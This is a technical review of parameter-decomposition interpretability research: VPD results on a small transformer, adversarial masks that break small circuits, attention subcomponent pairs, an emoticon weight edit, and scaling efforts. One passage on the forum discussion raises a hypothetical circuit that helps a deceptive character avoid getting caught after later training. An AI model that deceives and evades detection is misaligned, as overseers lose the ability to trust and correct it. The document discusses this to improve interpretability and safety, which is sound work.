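For the main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on The Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD left the token embeddings whole and decomposed the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters. Each layer has two of these matrices in its MLP and four in its attention layer. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model, but each step requires several runs of the model.

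The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. A token needs 205 of these on average, or about 2%. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so the decomposition describes what happens at one token with far fewer rank-one pieces than the full matrices contain.

The second layer has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 3,709 in the first layer and 3,472 in the last. On each token, 19 of the second layer's subcomponents are active, compared with 92 in the last layer. The second layer's MLP subcomponents also seem to interact with one another unusually often, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the decomposition of that layer.

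The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model with Delta removed and the subcomponents masked in several ways. It gives the next-token loss on new text and the share of pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains in the weights | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
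| All subcomponents in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 with all subcomponents in place shows that Delta contributes little to the model's performance. It does not show that the subcomponents are the right ones, because any split that adds up to the original weights would perform as well.

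In the rows based on importances, keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and choosing among 19. The masked model is only as good as the original was after 12% of its training, since a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. Random masks do better because they leave about half of each unneeded subcomponent in place. The subcomponents marked as unneeded must therefore contribute something together, even if removing any one of them raises the loss only slightly.

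Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the result for a 16-million-latent SAE, which recovered 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer. VPD recovers 8% to 27% with 24 matrices masked at once. The comparison is weak evidence because the measure depends on how flat each model's loss curve was by the end of training, and the two models differ greatly in size.

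They also point out that adding those masks to the training loss would easily make the importance-based rows almost perfect. A good score would then no longer be meaningful, because the parts could learn to give the right output under one particular set of masks, as a lookup table does, without describing the model any better.

### What happens under attack

The decomposition is much less robust to damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for these masks using different numbers of steps on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long.

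| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks on random subsets of the matrices give a divergence of about 0.24. After 20 steps of attack, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps, it does far worse than a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. This is because the masked model gives the right tokens almost no probability. The attack changed only what the importances allow, mostly subcomponents that are supposed to make no difference.

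### The princess who lost her crown

The attacks affect which circuit a researcher finds on a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active on this prompt, but many serve other predictions. To isolate the ones that predict "her", Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and learned new importances that kept "her" likely while using as few subcomponents as possible.

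They first did this in the simplest way, using the importances as masks, with no random or adversarial removals. Six subcomponents were enough, and these form two easy-to-understand paths.

The first path begins at "princess". Two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word and write a signal that also appears for women's names and text about women, though also for some scientific text. A value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer carry the signal to the next token, "lost". Removing this output subcomponent from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his", which is good evidence that the path matters there.

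The second path begins at "lost" and runs through two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP. The earlier one responds mainly to verbs, and its response depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second. The path makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, from 0.586 in the full model. With random masks on all the others, it is 0.969. For "The lady lost", the same six also give "her" a probability of 0.895, but this falls to 0.275 with random masks on the others. A researcher could reasonably conclude that these six subcomponents do all the important computation and that the others only interfere with it.

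But after four steps of the adversarial search, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. Repeating the selection with random masks, still without the search, gives a circuit of 14 subcomponents that fails just as badly.

When Bushnaq and colleagues included the search in the selection, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents. It contains the same two main paths. Under attack, its probability of "her" is 0.443, still below 0.586, so the larger circuit also leaves something out. The table compares the two circuits.

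| Circuit for "her" | Subcomponents | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected without attacks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Selected with attacks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit does so well because removing everything else also removes the parts that favour "his". Suppose the six parts give "her" a score of 3, while some other parts add 4 to the score of "his" and others subtract 4 from it. These other parts cancel in the full model, so removing them all changes nothing. But the search can keep the parts that raise the score of "his" and remove those that lower it, so that "his" scores 4 and beats "her". A full explanation of why the model writes "her" should include the parts that suppress "his", which the six-part circuit omits.

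None of the six parts belongs to a query or key matrix, which is another reason to doubt the circuit, independent of the attacks. If those matrices are masked to zero, all attention scores are zero, so every head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The original model carries the signal from "princess" using query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token and direct attention mainly to the previous position. So the small circuit produces the right word partly through a mechanism that the original doesn't use.

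### The prince's version

After "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Bushnaq and colleagues selected circuits for this prediction in the same two ways. The robust circuit has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 of them, at the same token positions, with the 150-subcomponent princess circuit. The shared subcomponents include the path from "lost" but not the path that carries the female signal. The probability of "his" is 1.000 with the importances as masks, 0.998 with random masks and 0.383 under attack.

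The overlap between the robust circuits is encouraging, because two prompts that differ in one word should share most of their computation, except the part that depends on gender.

Selection without attacks again gives six subcomponents. Four of them form a path from "prince", but they are less specific than their counterparts for "princess". They are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The researchers suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the kind of small circuit that the attacks had just shown to be misleading, so it needs to be tested on the robust circuits.

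### What this implies for other circuits

Many methods find circuits by masking. They look for the smallest set of parts that preserves a behaviour when every other part is set to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. In a forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues write that their results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most such methods, since few of these methods search for the most harmful removals.

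Some circuits described earlier fit this pattern. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues showed that a small set of parts is sufficient when everything else is set to its average value. As the princess example shows, such a test can reveal little about the other parts. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing the 200 neurons. The result is good evidence that those neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the rest are uninvolved.

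The doubt should be modest, however, because Bushnaq and colleagues examined only a few prompts in one small model and attacked their own circuits, not those of other researchers. Even a correct circuit made of neurons or SAE latents might fail such attacks, because those units, unlike VPD's subcomponents, aren't trained to withstand them. The selection also uses one prompt at a time, so the search can exploit accidents in that prompt's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by letting the search control only subcomponents that were active on the prompt, but some of the 150 may still be there only to withstand attacks that have little to do with how the model chooses a pronoun.

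Ordinary removals support their conclusion without using the search. On a prompt that ends inside an open angle bracket, removing the relevant attention outputs from one layer of the original model lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the circuit, with the importances as masks, leaves the probability at about 1.

### How much robustness is enough?

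Complete robustness to adversarial removal of circuits is probably the wrong goal. A network in superposition may contain many more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total would typically be around 0.3, which a network could tolerate if the real signal has a size of 1. But an unrestricted adversarial search could remove all the circuits that subtract and keep the roughly 500 that add, which would raise the noise to about 5, much larger than the signal. Requiring complete robustness would therefore make nearly every circuit count as important on every input, and the explanation would have to include nearly all of them.

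Whether such an attack should count depends partly on whether this noise belongs to the model's computation. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, treats interactions between parts as interference if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. On that view, an explanation may leave them out. Bushnaq and colleagues partly agree. They say that the unused circuits are somewhat involved in the output, but that this matters only in extremely rare combinations of masks and inputs. An explanation that omits them is mostly faithful and far shorter.

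Their practical answer is to consider which removals a researcher might want to make. For example, a researcher might remove the parts that are important in text about biology. The edited model should behave normally on other subjects, and these removals are very unlikely to match the noise in some unrelated text. If they did, the harm would probably be limited to that text. A fault in the decomposition would cause trouble on many texts, so the evaluation makes the search use one set of masks for a whole batch.

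This answer is reasonable, but it makes faithfulness depend on what a researcher plans to do, and it doesn't fully explain the results above. The divergence of 40.2 came from masks shared across 128 texts, so accidents in any single text can't explain it. The search still had tens of thousands of values to adjust, and it may have found noise common to that batch. Applying the same masks to new text would help settle this, since a large effect there would point to real faults in the split. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable with a better search and a more accurate importance predictor.

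The test may also be too strict because VPD groups subcomponents only after training. If two subcomponents form one component of rank two, a researcher would only ever remove them together, but during training the search can remove one and keep the other.

### Are these the simplest parts, or the only ones?

Researchers want a short description of a network's computation. As a proxy, VPD looks for a short description of the weights that an input uses, and it measures simplicity by rank and by how often a subcomponent is important. By these measures, two subcomponents that affect separate neurons are as simple as two that change each other's effects at thousands of shared neurons, although the second pair would be much harder to explain. Preliminary measurements suggest that most pairs interact little, apart from members of the same component and a few subcomponents that are almost always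 active. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that no general measure of computational simplicity exists yet.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* makes a more confident claim. It states that if VPD's parts sum to the original network, are simple, are rarely important and still behave like the model, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The results under adversarial attack show that the last of these conditions holds only in part. The parts also depend on the random values that training starts from. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different starting values and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces. Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the runs agree to some extent,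 but most pieces have no close match.

The number of subcomponents in use therefore varies much less between runs than the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, differences between runs wouldn't show that any decomposition is wrong, but a claim about a particular subcomponent would need to be checked in other runs.

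### Objections from the forum discussion

In the forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao and colleagues object that VPD has worked only on a four-layer model and produces uninterpretable parts in larger ones.

A commenter on the post raised a different concern, that VPD looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits that matter most for safety may be useful on many. For example, a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid getting caught might rarely be active on the text a model first learns from, but be far more active after later training if it came to drive the model's behaviour.

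According to the reply, VPD can find parts that are in constant use. In the second layer, a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent account for the general tendency to attend to recent tokens, and both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The reply also included a concession that VPD would work poorly if many circuits in the same layer were active at every position of every text. If two circuits are often active but not always at the same time, separating them should lower the training loss, so VPD can do it in principle, but whether it can in practice is still unknown.

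This answers only part of the concern. The example shows that VPD can find one circuit that is almost always active, while the commenter's case would require it to separate several. If a circuit becomes common only after later training, researchers would also need to decompose the later model on the kind of text where that circuit is active. Bushnaq and colleagues propose applying VPD to narrower sets of text and to the weight changes from later training, but only as future work.

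## What features can be inferred from the circuits found in the weights?

VPD returns about 10,000 pairs of vectors but doesn't indicate what each pair does. To infer the feature behind a subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence: the inputs on which it is important, the inputs that produce a strong reading along its read direction, and the effects of its write direction on later parts of the model.

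One subcomponent in the second layer's attention output matrix is important mainly on tokens between an opening angle bracket and the closing one. Its read direction picks up what the layer's heads have copied from earlier tokens, and its write direction slightly raises a subcomponent in the next layer that directs attention to opening brackets. The likely feature is therefore "inside an unclosed angle bracket", which describes a token's context rather than the token itself. This description is imperfect because the subcomponent is also important after a backslash.

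The weights alone aren't enough to name a feature, because finding the inputs where a subcomponent matters requires running the model on text. For each subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, up to 30 excerpts in which the subcomponent was important, along with the tokens that most often accompany it, and had Gemini write a label of about eight words. The labels are useful as an index but miss some patterns. For example, two query subcomponents are important mostly near the very start of a text, but their labels don't mention this.

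### Causal importance and subcomponent activation

A subcomponent can be "active" in two senses. It can have a high causal importance, or it can have a high subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly the current input points along the read direction:

$$a_c(x) = \|u_c\|\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

The length of $u_c$ appears because $v_c \cdot x$ has no fixed scale. Doubling $u_c$ and halving $v_c$ halves $v_c \cdot x$ but leaves the matrix unchanged.

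A subcomponent's activation depends only on what enters its matrix, but its importance also depends on everything that happens afterwards. It can have a high activation and an importance of 0 if later parts of the model cancel what it writes or don't use it. Because of superposition, unrelated features also add small amounts to its activation, like the −0.5 in the triangle example. A subcomponent with zero activation should have an importance of 0, because it writes nothing.

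The sign of a subcomponent's activation is arbitrary, since reversing both of the subcomponent's vectors flips the sign but leaves the matrix unchanged. But opposite signs within one subcomponent can mean different things. According to its label, one value subcomponent in the second layer activates positively on function words and negatively on content words.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs

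The two measures differ most in attention. Each layer has six heads, numbered 0 to 5, and the query matrix has one block of rows per head. A query subcomponent has a single read direction $v_c$, but its write direction divides into six parts, $u_c^0$ to $u_c^5$, so it can contribute to the queries of every head at once. Key subcomponents have the same form.

To find the score that head $h$ gives to an earlier position $s$ from the current position $t$, we can write out both vectors in terms of subcomponents. The query is $\sum_c u_c^h\,(v_c\cdot x_t)$ and the key is $\sum_{c'} u_{c'}^h\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s)$. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which puts a rotation $R_\tau$ between them that depends only on the distance $\tau = t - s$. The score is their dot product, and multiplying out the two sums gives

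$$Z^h_{ts} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c\cdot x_t)\;\Big[(u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\Big]\;(v_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

This leaves out a constant scale and the small leftover part of each matrix. Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents and is the product of a reading at the current token, a reading at the earlier token, and a factor in brackets that is fixed for each head and distance. As in a transcoder's attributions, the text affects only the readings.

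Suppose the readings are 2 and 3, and the fixed factor is 0.5 at a distance of one token and −0.1 at a distance of ten. The pair then adds 3 to the score of the previous token and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token ten back. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so this multiplies the previous token's weight by about 20 and roughly halves the distant token's weight, relative to the other tokens.

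The second layer uses only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the fixed factor for each pair at every distance and looked for the strongest ones. They chose the signs in the plot using each subcomponent's average reading on tokens where it is important, so this step also uses some text.

### Previous-token attention across several heads

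Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, head 1 of the second layer gives that token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the pair that stands out in the plot. They are the two subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues mentioned in reply to the forum commenter, and both are almost always important. In several heads, their fixed factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Both subcomponents also have substantial weights outside head 1.

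Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing number 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. No other removal had a distinguishable effect. This test removes number 316's interactions with every key subcomponent, so it doesn't isolate the pair. But on individual prompts, subtracting only the pair's term from the scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Together, these results are strong evidence that the pair produces this behaviour in several heads at once.

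Query subcomponent 316 also helps direct attention back to the most recent boundary, such as a punctuation mark, bracket or line break. It does this with key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly these boundaries. The two interact most strongly at longer distances, but the range differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while head 2 attends only weakly, and only to very recent ones. A query subcomponent that is active almost everywhere therefore has no informative feature of its own, and we can learn what it does only from the keys it pairs with.

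### Why it matters that a computation is spread over heads

The other heads in this layer also attend to the previous token, and head 1 spends 40% of its attention elsewhere. "Previous-token head" is therefore an incomplete label for head 1, though a researcher who studied the layer one head at a time would probably choose it. Removing the head to test the label would disrupt several behaviours and leave part of the previous-token attention in place. Removing one pair's term from the scores avoids both problems.

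The heads may share this job because each has only 128 dimensions and so can copy only part of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions the heads read when copying information, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. This suggests the heads carry forward different information from the same recent tokens, although the researchers describe the evidence as weak.

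The decomposition might make attention look somewhat more distributed than it is. VPD treats the six blocks as one matrix and penalises each important subcomponent, so training favours one subcomponent over six whenever several heads read the same direction. But it can merge them only if they read the same direction, since otherwise the sum would have rank above one. The ablation results also don't depend on how the penalty counts subcomponents.

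VPD cannot automatically find these pairs. Its grouping step joins subcomponents that are important at the same token position, but a query and the key it interacts with usually act at different positions. Researchers have to match queries with keys by examining the fixed factors.

### A detector for "it is"

The feature inferred for query subcomponent 308 depends heavily on whether we look at its activation or its importance. Its activation is high on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "becomes", so its read direction suggests the feature "a linking verb". But its importance is usually 0 in phrases such as "he was" and "they are", and high in phrases such as "it is" and "there was".

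The formula for the scores explains the difference. A strong reading at the verb has little effect unless an earlier token also produces a strong reading for a matching key subcomponent. Query subcomponent 308 interacts most strongly with two key subcomponents, mainly in head 3 and less so in head 5. Key subcomponent 218 responds to "it", and key subcomponent 485 responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". When a verb follows "he", neither key is active, so the model can do without query subcomponent 308.

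By Sharkey's definition, the feature for the pair 308 and 218 is "a linking verb with 'it' earlier in the text". This is less precise than a grammarian's category, because the pair responds both to "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, and to "it is mine", where "it" refers to an object. The pair can also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model needs such detectors because different kinds of text follow these constructions. They leave open whether the imprecision comes from the model's small size or the layer's early position.

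The evidence for this pair is weaker than for previous-token attention, because Bushnaq and colleagues examined the pair's contributions on example prompts but report no ablation test. All these pairs also come from a single VPD run and from the layer whose decomposition the researchers trust least, although they mainly doubt the decomposition of its MLP.

### Attribution between subcomponents

To trace a computation through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly each subcomponent affects each later one on a given prompt. The attribution from source $c'$ to target $c$ is

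$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is the plain reading $v \cdot x$, and $g_{c'}$ is the source's causal importance. The asterisk means that the gradient can't pass through any other subcomponent between the source and the target, so it measures only the direct effect. A direct effect can still skip several layers through the residual stream.

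Suppose the source has a reading of 3 and an importance of 1. Each unit of its reading raises the target by 0.5 directly and by 0.8 through a third subcomponent, so the ordinary gradient is 1.3. With the path through the third subcomponent blocked, the gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The indirect effect appears in the graph as separate connections through the third subcomponent. If the source's importance were 0, the attribution would be 0 whatever its reading.

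Unlike transcoder attribution graphs, which freeze attention patterns, these graphs include query and key subcomponents, so they can partly show why a head attended where it did. Another difference is that the gradient passes through the model's own neurons and attention weights, so its value changes from prompt to prompt, and it underestimates a source's effect when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

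### Closing an angle bracket

After `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial masks to select a circuit of 158 subcomponents for this prediction. Most of them seem to specialise in closing brackets and other delimiters.

The information starts at the opening bracket. In the second layer, the query at "v" is subcomponent 316, which is always active, and the keys at the opening bracket are subcomponents 329 and 119. The model therefore attends to the bracket partly because it is recent and partly because it is a boundary. Eight value subcomponents copy information from the bracket. Three respond mainly to angle brackets, and others to brackets or punctuation in general. At "v", five output subcomponents write the result to the residual stream, including the one for being inside an unclosed angle bracket.

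The third layer attends to the bracket again, through a more specific mechanism. Two query subcomponents at "v" receive strong attributions from earlier parts of the model, and one of them depends notably on the second layer's attention output. They interact with key subcomponents that respond to opening brackets and quotation marks. The model thus seems to first detect that it is inside a bracket and then attend to the bracket that needs closing. The last layer attends to earlier tokens only through the general mechanism.

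Finally, one MLP output subcomponent in the third layer and one in the last layer directly raise the score of the closing angle bracket. The third-layer subcomponent also acts through the last layer's MLP.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested these steps by removing the circuit's subcomponents from the original model.

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
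| Second layer, attention outputs | 0.015 |
| Third layer, attention outputs | 0.020 |
| Last layer, all attention outputs but one | 0.498 |
| Third layer, main MLP output | 0.243 |
| Last layer, main MLP output | 0.158 |
| Both main MLP outputs | 0.046 |

The exception in the last layer is an output subcomponent that seems to set the overall size of the activations. Removing it ruins the prediction, probably for reasons unrelated to brackets.

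The most informative result is that removing the third layer's attention outputs shifts probability to other closing delimiters. The probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of a square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. Removing the two MLP outputs likewise shifts probability to other delimiters. These results suggest that these parts help determine which kind of delimiter the model closes, rather than whether it closes one. The large drop after removing the second layer's outputs is less specific evidence, since it would be expected under almost any account in which attention carries the information.

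The circuit also led to a correct prediction. None of its queries seemed to depend on the comma before "v", which suggested that the model might also close the bracket after "u". The closing bracket is the model's top prediction there, though with a lower probability of 0.119. But all these results concern one short prompt. The claim that the third layer's search depends on the second layer's output also rests on attributions and labels, and no experiment removed only that connection to test it.

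### Rewriting one write direction

If a subcomponent's read direction isolates a feature, changing its write direction should change the model's behavior mainly when that feature is present. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of the six so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", which makes a surprised face.

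The edit keeps the read direction $v$ and replaces the write direction $u$ with $-\alpha\,\hat{u}_o$, where $\hat{u}_o$ has length one and points in the direction that raises the score of "o":

$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o\right)v^\top$$

The edit has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. With $\alpha = 3$ and a reading of −2, the edited subcomponent adds $6\,\hat{u}_o$ to the residual stream. On an ordinary colon the reading is close to zero, so the subcomponent adds almost nothing. The edit needs no training.

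Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA adapters, a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to the original one. They trained adapters for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" after the emoticon's first character and leave other predictions unchanged. They compared the probability of "o" with the side effects, measured as KL divergence from the original model.

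| Adapter | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | Adapter better | Manual edit better |
| Trained on 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The manual edit outperforms only adapters trained on very little data, and only on text unlike their training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They add that this was the first technique they tried, and that the layer after the edit may cause some of the side effects. They think such edits could be useful when labelled data is scarce or people need to understand the change.

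The experiment measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent was important, so it doesn't establish the broader claim in Goodfire's summary that the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces. The other five subcomponents may cover emoticons that this one misses. The edit shows that the read direction separates emoticons from other text fairly well, but it provides no evidence about what the original write direction did, because it overwrites that direction. A read direction from another method, such as a transcoder latent, might have worked equally well, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

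### What the subcomponents and graphs leave unexplained

Some subcomponents haven't been matched to a single feature, such as the one on the path from "princess" that also responds to some scientific text. In the bracket circuit, one of the second layer's five output subcomponents is active on short passages that seem to end at some closing delimiter, but the researchers couldn't work out which. Such a subcomponent may do several unrelated jobs, or one job that nobody has recognised.

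A rank-one subcomponent could in theory hold more than two mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same input or output neurons, so each group can merge into a single subcomponent. VPD penalizes frequent use of a subcomponent, which discourages such merging but evidently doesn't prevent all of it.

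Attribution graphs are also limited because they show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them. A computational graph would include those functions, so someone could calculate the output from the graph alone. Suppose two subcomponents have readings $p = q = 1$, and the target is either $p + q$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$. The slope for each input is 1 in either case, so the graph shows the same two attributions of 1. But if $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the first function gives 1, while the second gives 0 because it requires both inputs.

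The missing function is nearly linear for query, key, value and MLP input matrices, and should be easy to write down. It is harder to write down for MLP output matrices, where each reading combines thousands of neurons, and each neuron may depend on many subcomponents at once. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most of these interactions to be weak, because unrelated circuits would produce errors if they strongly affected each other's neurons. Their preliminary measure of interaction multiplies how far two subcomponents share neurons by how often both are important together, but it doesn't measure whether the interaction changes the model's output. They have identified many of the bracket circuit's parts and the main routes between them, but not the functions that the MLPs compute.

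## Can weight decomposition be made to work in larger models?

VPD split 28 million weights in a four-layer model, while many open models have billions of weights in dozens of layers. Bushnaq and colleagues want to scale the method further, but it requires a lot of compute as the model grows.

The subcomponents take a lot of memory to store. Each one needs a number for every row and every column of its matrix, so splitting a square matrix into as many subcomponents as it has rows already takes twice as many numbers as the matrix contains. Superposition requires even more subcomponents. When Cao and colleagues split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small with a related method, they gave each matrix 6,144 subcomponents, eight times its smaller dimension. The read and write directions contain about a billion numbers in total, compared with 85 million weights in the original matrices.

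The network that predicts causal importance also grows with the language model, because a deeper or wider model has more activations to process and more importances to predict. In VPD's main experiment, this network was already about eight times as large as the language model.

Each training step also runs the language model about five times: once unmasked, once with random masks and three times to search for damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need a longer search. SPD, the earlier stochastic method, used a separate run to mask each matrix alone, which would add 24 runs per step for their model. VPD replaces these with a single run that masks a random subset of the matrices at each token position.

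### The stochastic method on transformers

Decomposing a model for only a narrow set of text could take much less compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* tried an extreme version of this in 2025 by applying SPD to GPT-2 small with just two sentences.

The researchers first had to adapt SPD to text. Its importance predictors process one token at a time, so if "bank" occurs twice in a sentence and both occurrences enter a matrix as the same vector, the predictors assign them the same importance, even when a later word depends on only one of them. They therefore added a small attention network that lets the predictors use information from other positions. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training on a toy model from about 10 steps per second to 6.

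The toy model had two attention layers with one head each. It received 64 tokens in which a special marker appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and had to predict the token that followed the first marker. This requires the token after the first marker to attend back to that marker, and the final marker to then attend to that token and copy it. SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix and needed only one in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, which makes sense because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

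This matches the expected circuit, although the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original's (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). Training compared only the predictions at the final token, so the first layer may have changed at positions that don't affect the answer.

The two sentences for GPT-2 small were "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, a decomposition can introduce a new shortcut in weights that neither sentence uses, such as a part in the last layer that directly favours "golf". To discourage this, the researchers masked only a random subset of layers at a time and left the original weights in the rest.

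They found 96 subcomponents in use. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these subcomponents' directions in the original model greatly reduced the probability of the right sport and had little effect on 100 other facts. The edited model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

This shows that SPD can find directions that matter for a chosen fact, but it is weak evidence that the method scales. The GPT-2 experiment used the older predictors without attention, and the paper reports neither adversarial removals nor the decomposed model's loss on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues also say the experiment covered only part of the model. The count of 96 is also somewhat misleading, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends evenly to all tokens.

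The claim that the first MLP layer stores the fact is also uncertain. The researchers show that editing a later layer can change the model's answer, even though the model still answers correctly when that whole layer is set to zero. Similarly, suppressing a direction that reads "Woods" might stop the model from recognising the name rather than remove a link to golf. Testing whether the edited model still knows other facts about Woods would help distinguish these two explanations.

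### Tying weight parts to activations

Cao and colleagues suggest that VPD is hard to scale partly because it learns from the model's final output. A change to one matrix has to pass through all the later layers before it affects the training loss. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), compares outputs at the matrix itself. It also requires each rank-one subcomponent to share an on-off switch with an SAE latent.

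Ideally, they would measure how much removing each subcomponent changes each activation feature, and favour subcomponents that affect only a few. With 24,576 of each, that would take about 600 million interventions per training step. ASPD instead pairs subcomponent $c$ with latent $c$ from the start. An encoder reads the residual stream $r$ and produces latents $s(r)$, of which about 32 per token are active. If $x$ is the input to the matrix $W$ and $y = Wx$ is its output, ASPD approximates $y$ as

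$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\,:\,s_c(r)>0} (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

and minimises, apart from scaling factors,

$$\|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \|r-\mathrm{dec}(s(r))\|^2$$

The first term requires the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. The second is an ordinary SAE reconstruction loss, with $\mathrm{dec}$ as the decoder. Suppose latent 7 responds to names and $v_7 \cdot x = 2$. If the latent is active, subcomponent 7 writes $2u_7$. Otherwise it writes nothing, even though $v_7 \cdot x$ is still 2.

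A transcoder trained on a single matrix is a special case in which the read direction also serves as the switch and the second term disappears, so Cao and colleagues count transcoders as a form of parameter decomposition. But neither ASPD nor the transcoder meets the original condition that the parts add up to $W$.

They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3-8B. They trained on 2 billion tokens each time. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four excerpts that activate one subcomponent and one that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

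To measure editing, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and chose a target latent. They subtracted from the weights the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on that latent, then measured what share of the total change in latents was in the target latent. The table divides this share by the share for randomly chosen subcomponents, so 1 means no better than random. "VPD + local" adds ASPD's first loss term to VPD.

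| Method | Odd one out, GPT-2 | Odd one out, Gemma | Odd one out, Qwen | Editing, GPT-2 | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
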